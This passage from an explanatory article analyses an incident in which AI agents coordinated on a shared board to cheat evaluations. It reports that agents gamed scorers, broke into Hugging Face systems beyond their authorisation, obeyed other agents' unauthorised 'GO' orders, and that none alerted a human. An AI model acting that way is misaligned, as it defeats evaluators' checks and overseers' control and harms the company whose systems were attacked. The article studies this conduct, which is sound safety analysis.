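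Working on a general way to cheat took more effort than posting an answer. But agents with impossible tasks had little else they could do to pass, and each could hope to use the result. Unlike free-riders in a public goods game, they had no obvious way to gain by holding back, because the effort they saved wouldn't help them pass.

#### When helping carried a real risk

Some agents did risk their own tasks. In one project, agents set up programs to send information about the scorer to the board after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running. A fault in such a program could make its agent fail its task, and success would help only the other agents. In another, agents tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether a modified version would replace it. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task too. One coordinator told a volunteer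 to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

The size of this sacrifice depended on the agent's chance of passing. Suppose this chance was *p*, and an experiment would eliminate that chance but add *g* to the expected number of passes among the other agents. An agent that valued the total number of passes would run the experiment if *g* was greater than *p*. A selfish agent would refuse if *p* was above zero, but would lose nothing by running the experiment if *p* was zero.

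Many volunteers seem to have been close to that last case. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and if an agent was poisoned, they used that to persuade it. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated before agreeing, reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero". Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish what happened in that agent's experiment.

This pattern is also consistent with a shared goal, because a group trying to maximise its total passes would choose volunteers with the least to lose. We would learn more from agents that still had a good chance of passing.

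One such case is evidence against a shared goal. The agent that invented the method for reporting on the scorer deleted its own reporting program minutes before submitting its work. It put the program's risk to its task at more than 10%, and possibly more than 20%. Assuming 300 other agents could have used the information, a 20% risk would have been worth taking for the group if the information raised each one's chance of passing by more than about 0.07 percentage points. The agent thought the board already had strong evidence, so it may have judged the benefit to be even smaller than this. But Wijk and colleagues' account of its reasoning suggests that it mainly weighed the experiment against its own chance of passing.

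Another agent promised to try crashing its target program, then sought to put it off for two hours. A second agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. This is closer to a real sacrifice, although the agent also thought that being poisoned had lowered its chance of passing. Wijk and colleagues aren't certain that it ran the experiment.

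#### Leaving one's own task

OpenAI found that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and worked on whatever might be useful to the group. One described itself as having "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others worked on tools for another agent's task, or passed on their notes as their runs were ending.

But an agent gives up little by leaving a task it can't solve. Almost all the tasks on the board were ones no model had ever solved, so these examples don't show whether an instance would abandon a task it was likely to complete. Anderson considers it an important open question how readily agents will abandon their own task for a group's.

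### Agents that refused

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. At most 53 didn't, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

A few agents clearly refused to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised it as malicious and decided to stay away. OpenAI quotes two more, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent took part but chose not to use a credential that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines.

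Agents also set limits for each other. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email had found working Hugging Face credentials and the flaw that made the attack possible, so it was evidently willing to break into a company's systems but not to deceive a person.

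No agent is known to have alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered doing so, but none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

The high rate of joining is also weak evidence of how a typical instance would behave. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that found it may have been unusually easy to recruit.

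### Four possible explanations

The agents might have coordinated for several reasons, which predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| **A shared goal** | Agents give up a good chance of passing if the others gain more |
| **Separate goals that sharing serves** | Agents share when it is cheap or useful to them, but protect their own chances |
| **Similar reasoning** | Agents make the same discoveries and mistakes without copying each other |
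| **Training to defer** | Agents follow assignments and wait for permission, even if they don't expect to benefit |

#### Shared or separate goals

Separate goals can explain most of the ordinary sharing. Agents mostly came to the board because they were stuck, and almost all the attackers in the sample wanted information that could help them pass. They also preferred work that would help with their own tasks. Each agent's assignment was to retrieve its own flag, an agent-relative objective, so the instructions gave them no shared utility.

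This explanation fits less well with the generosity that Wijk and colleagues describe. They noticed no free-riding, such as agents working only on their own tasks while encouraging others to do the generally useful work. Explicit trades were also rare, although selfish agents might be expected to bargain. Agents also shared information freely when doing so had no clear benefit for them. Sharing took little effort, so either a little concern for the others or a habit of being helpful would be enough to explain it.

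Some agents overwrote each other's work, and one complained that another was blocking its queue and ignoring requests to pause. These conflicts don't settle whether the agents had competing goals, because agents that share a goal can also get in each other's way.

#### Similar reasoning

Several agents had the same ideas independently. A different group had started a message board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about the earlier one. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. Agents also understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and worked on similar tasks.

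Similarity can explain why so many agents tried to communicate and why they understood each other's messages, but not why they helped. Hofstadter's argument could explain the help if each agent thought that sharing its own findings meant its copies would probably share theirs. None of the seven reasons in the classification involves this kind of reasoning.

The agents also influenced each other directly, and the resulting behaviour can look like similar reasoning. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued because the task was impossible and it had "peers doing it". That agent was following the others' example, so its choice wasn't independent evidence of how similar the agents were.

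Instances that share weights can also behave differently depending on their instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100.

#### Training to work with other agents

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. The internal model's training was meant to improve persistence and collaboration between agents, according to a passage from OpenAI's report quoted by the news site CyberScoop. OpenAI believes the habit of collaborating carried over to situations where agents were supposed to work alone.

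Some evidence for this predates the incident. In May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file it couldn't get. In its technical report, OpenAI says that such improvised communication was rare, and that training reinforced it. During one of the training runs for the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

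Reinforcement alone could easily teach an agent to ask for answers, because receiving one can raise its score. It is less clear how an agent scored individually would learn to reply, since the benefit goes to another agent. Training in teams, where helping a teammate improves the result, could explain the replies.

Deference also fits some behaviour that the other explanations don't predict as well. One agent became a major coordinator, sending about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that came from it, directly or through others. An agent considering a risky experiment reasoned that "We should obey collective". Another had paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, but it continued when a third agent, which had no authority to permit this, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

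Not every agent deferred to others, as the refusals and ignored pause requests show. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the sample gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining the attack. Training therefore seems more likely to have made agents easier to recruit and direct than to have been their main reason for taking part. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate the role of training, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a similar model trained without subagents.

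Mythos 5 could provide a partial test. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training with subagents, but this is unconfirmed. If Anthropic doesn't, such training can't be necessary for this kind of coordination.

OpenAI is now creating training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This could stop an agent from obeying a stranger's "GO". It might do much less to stop agents from trading answers, because an agent can see that another's answer would be useful without deferring to anyone.
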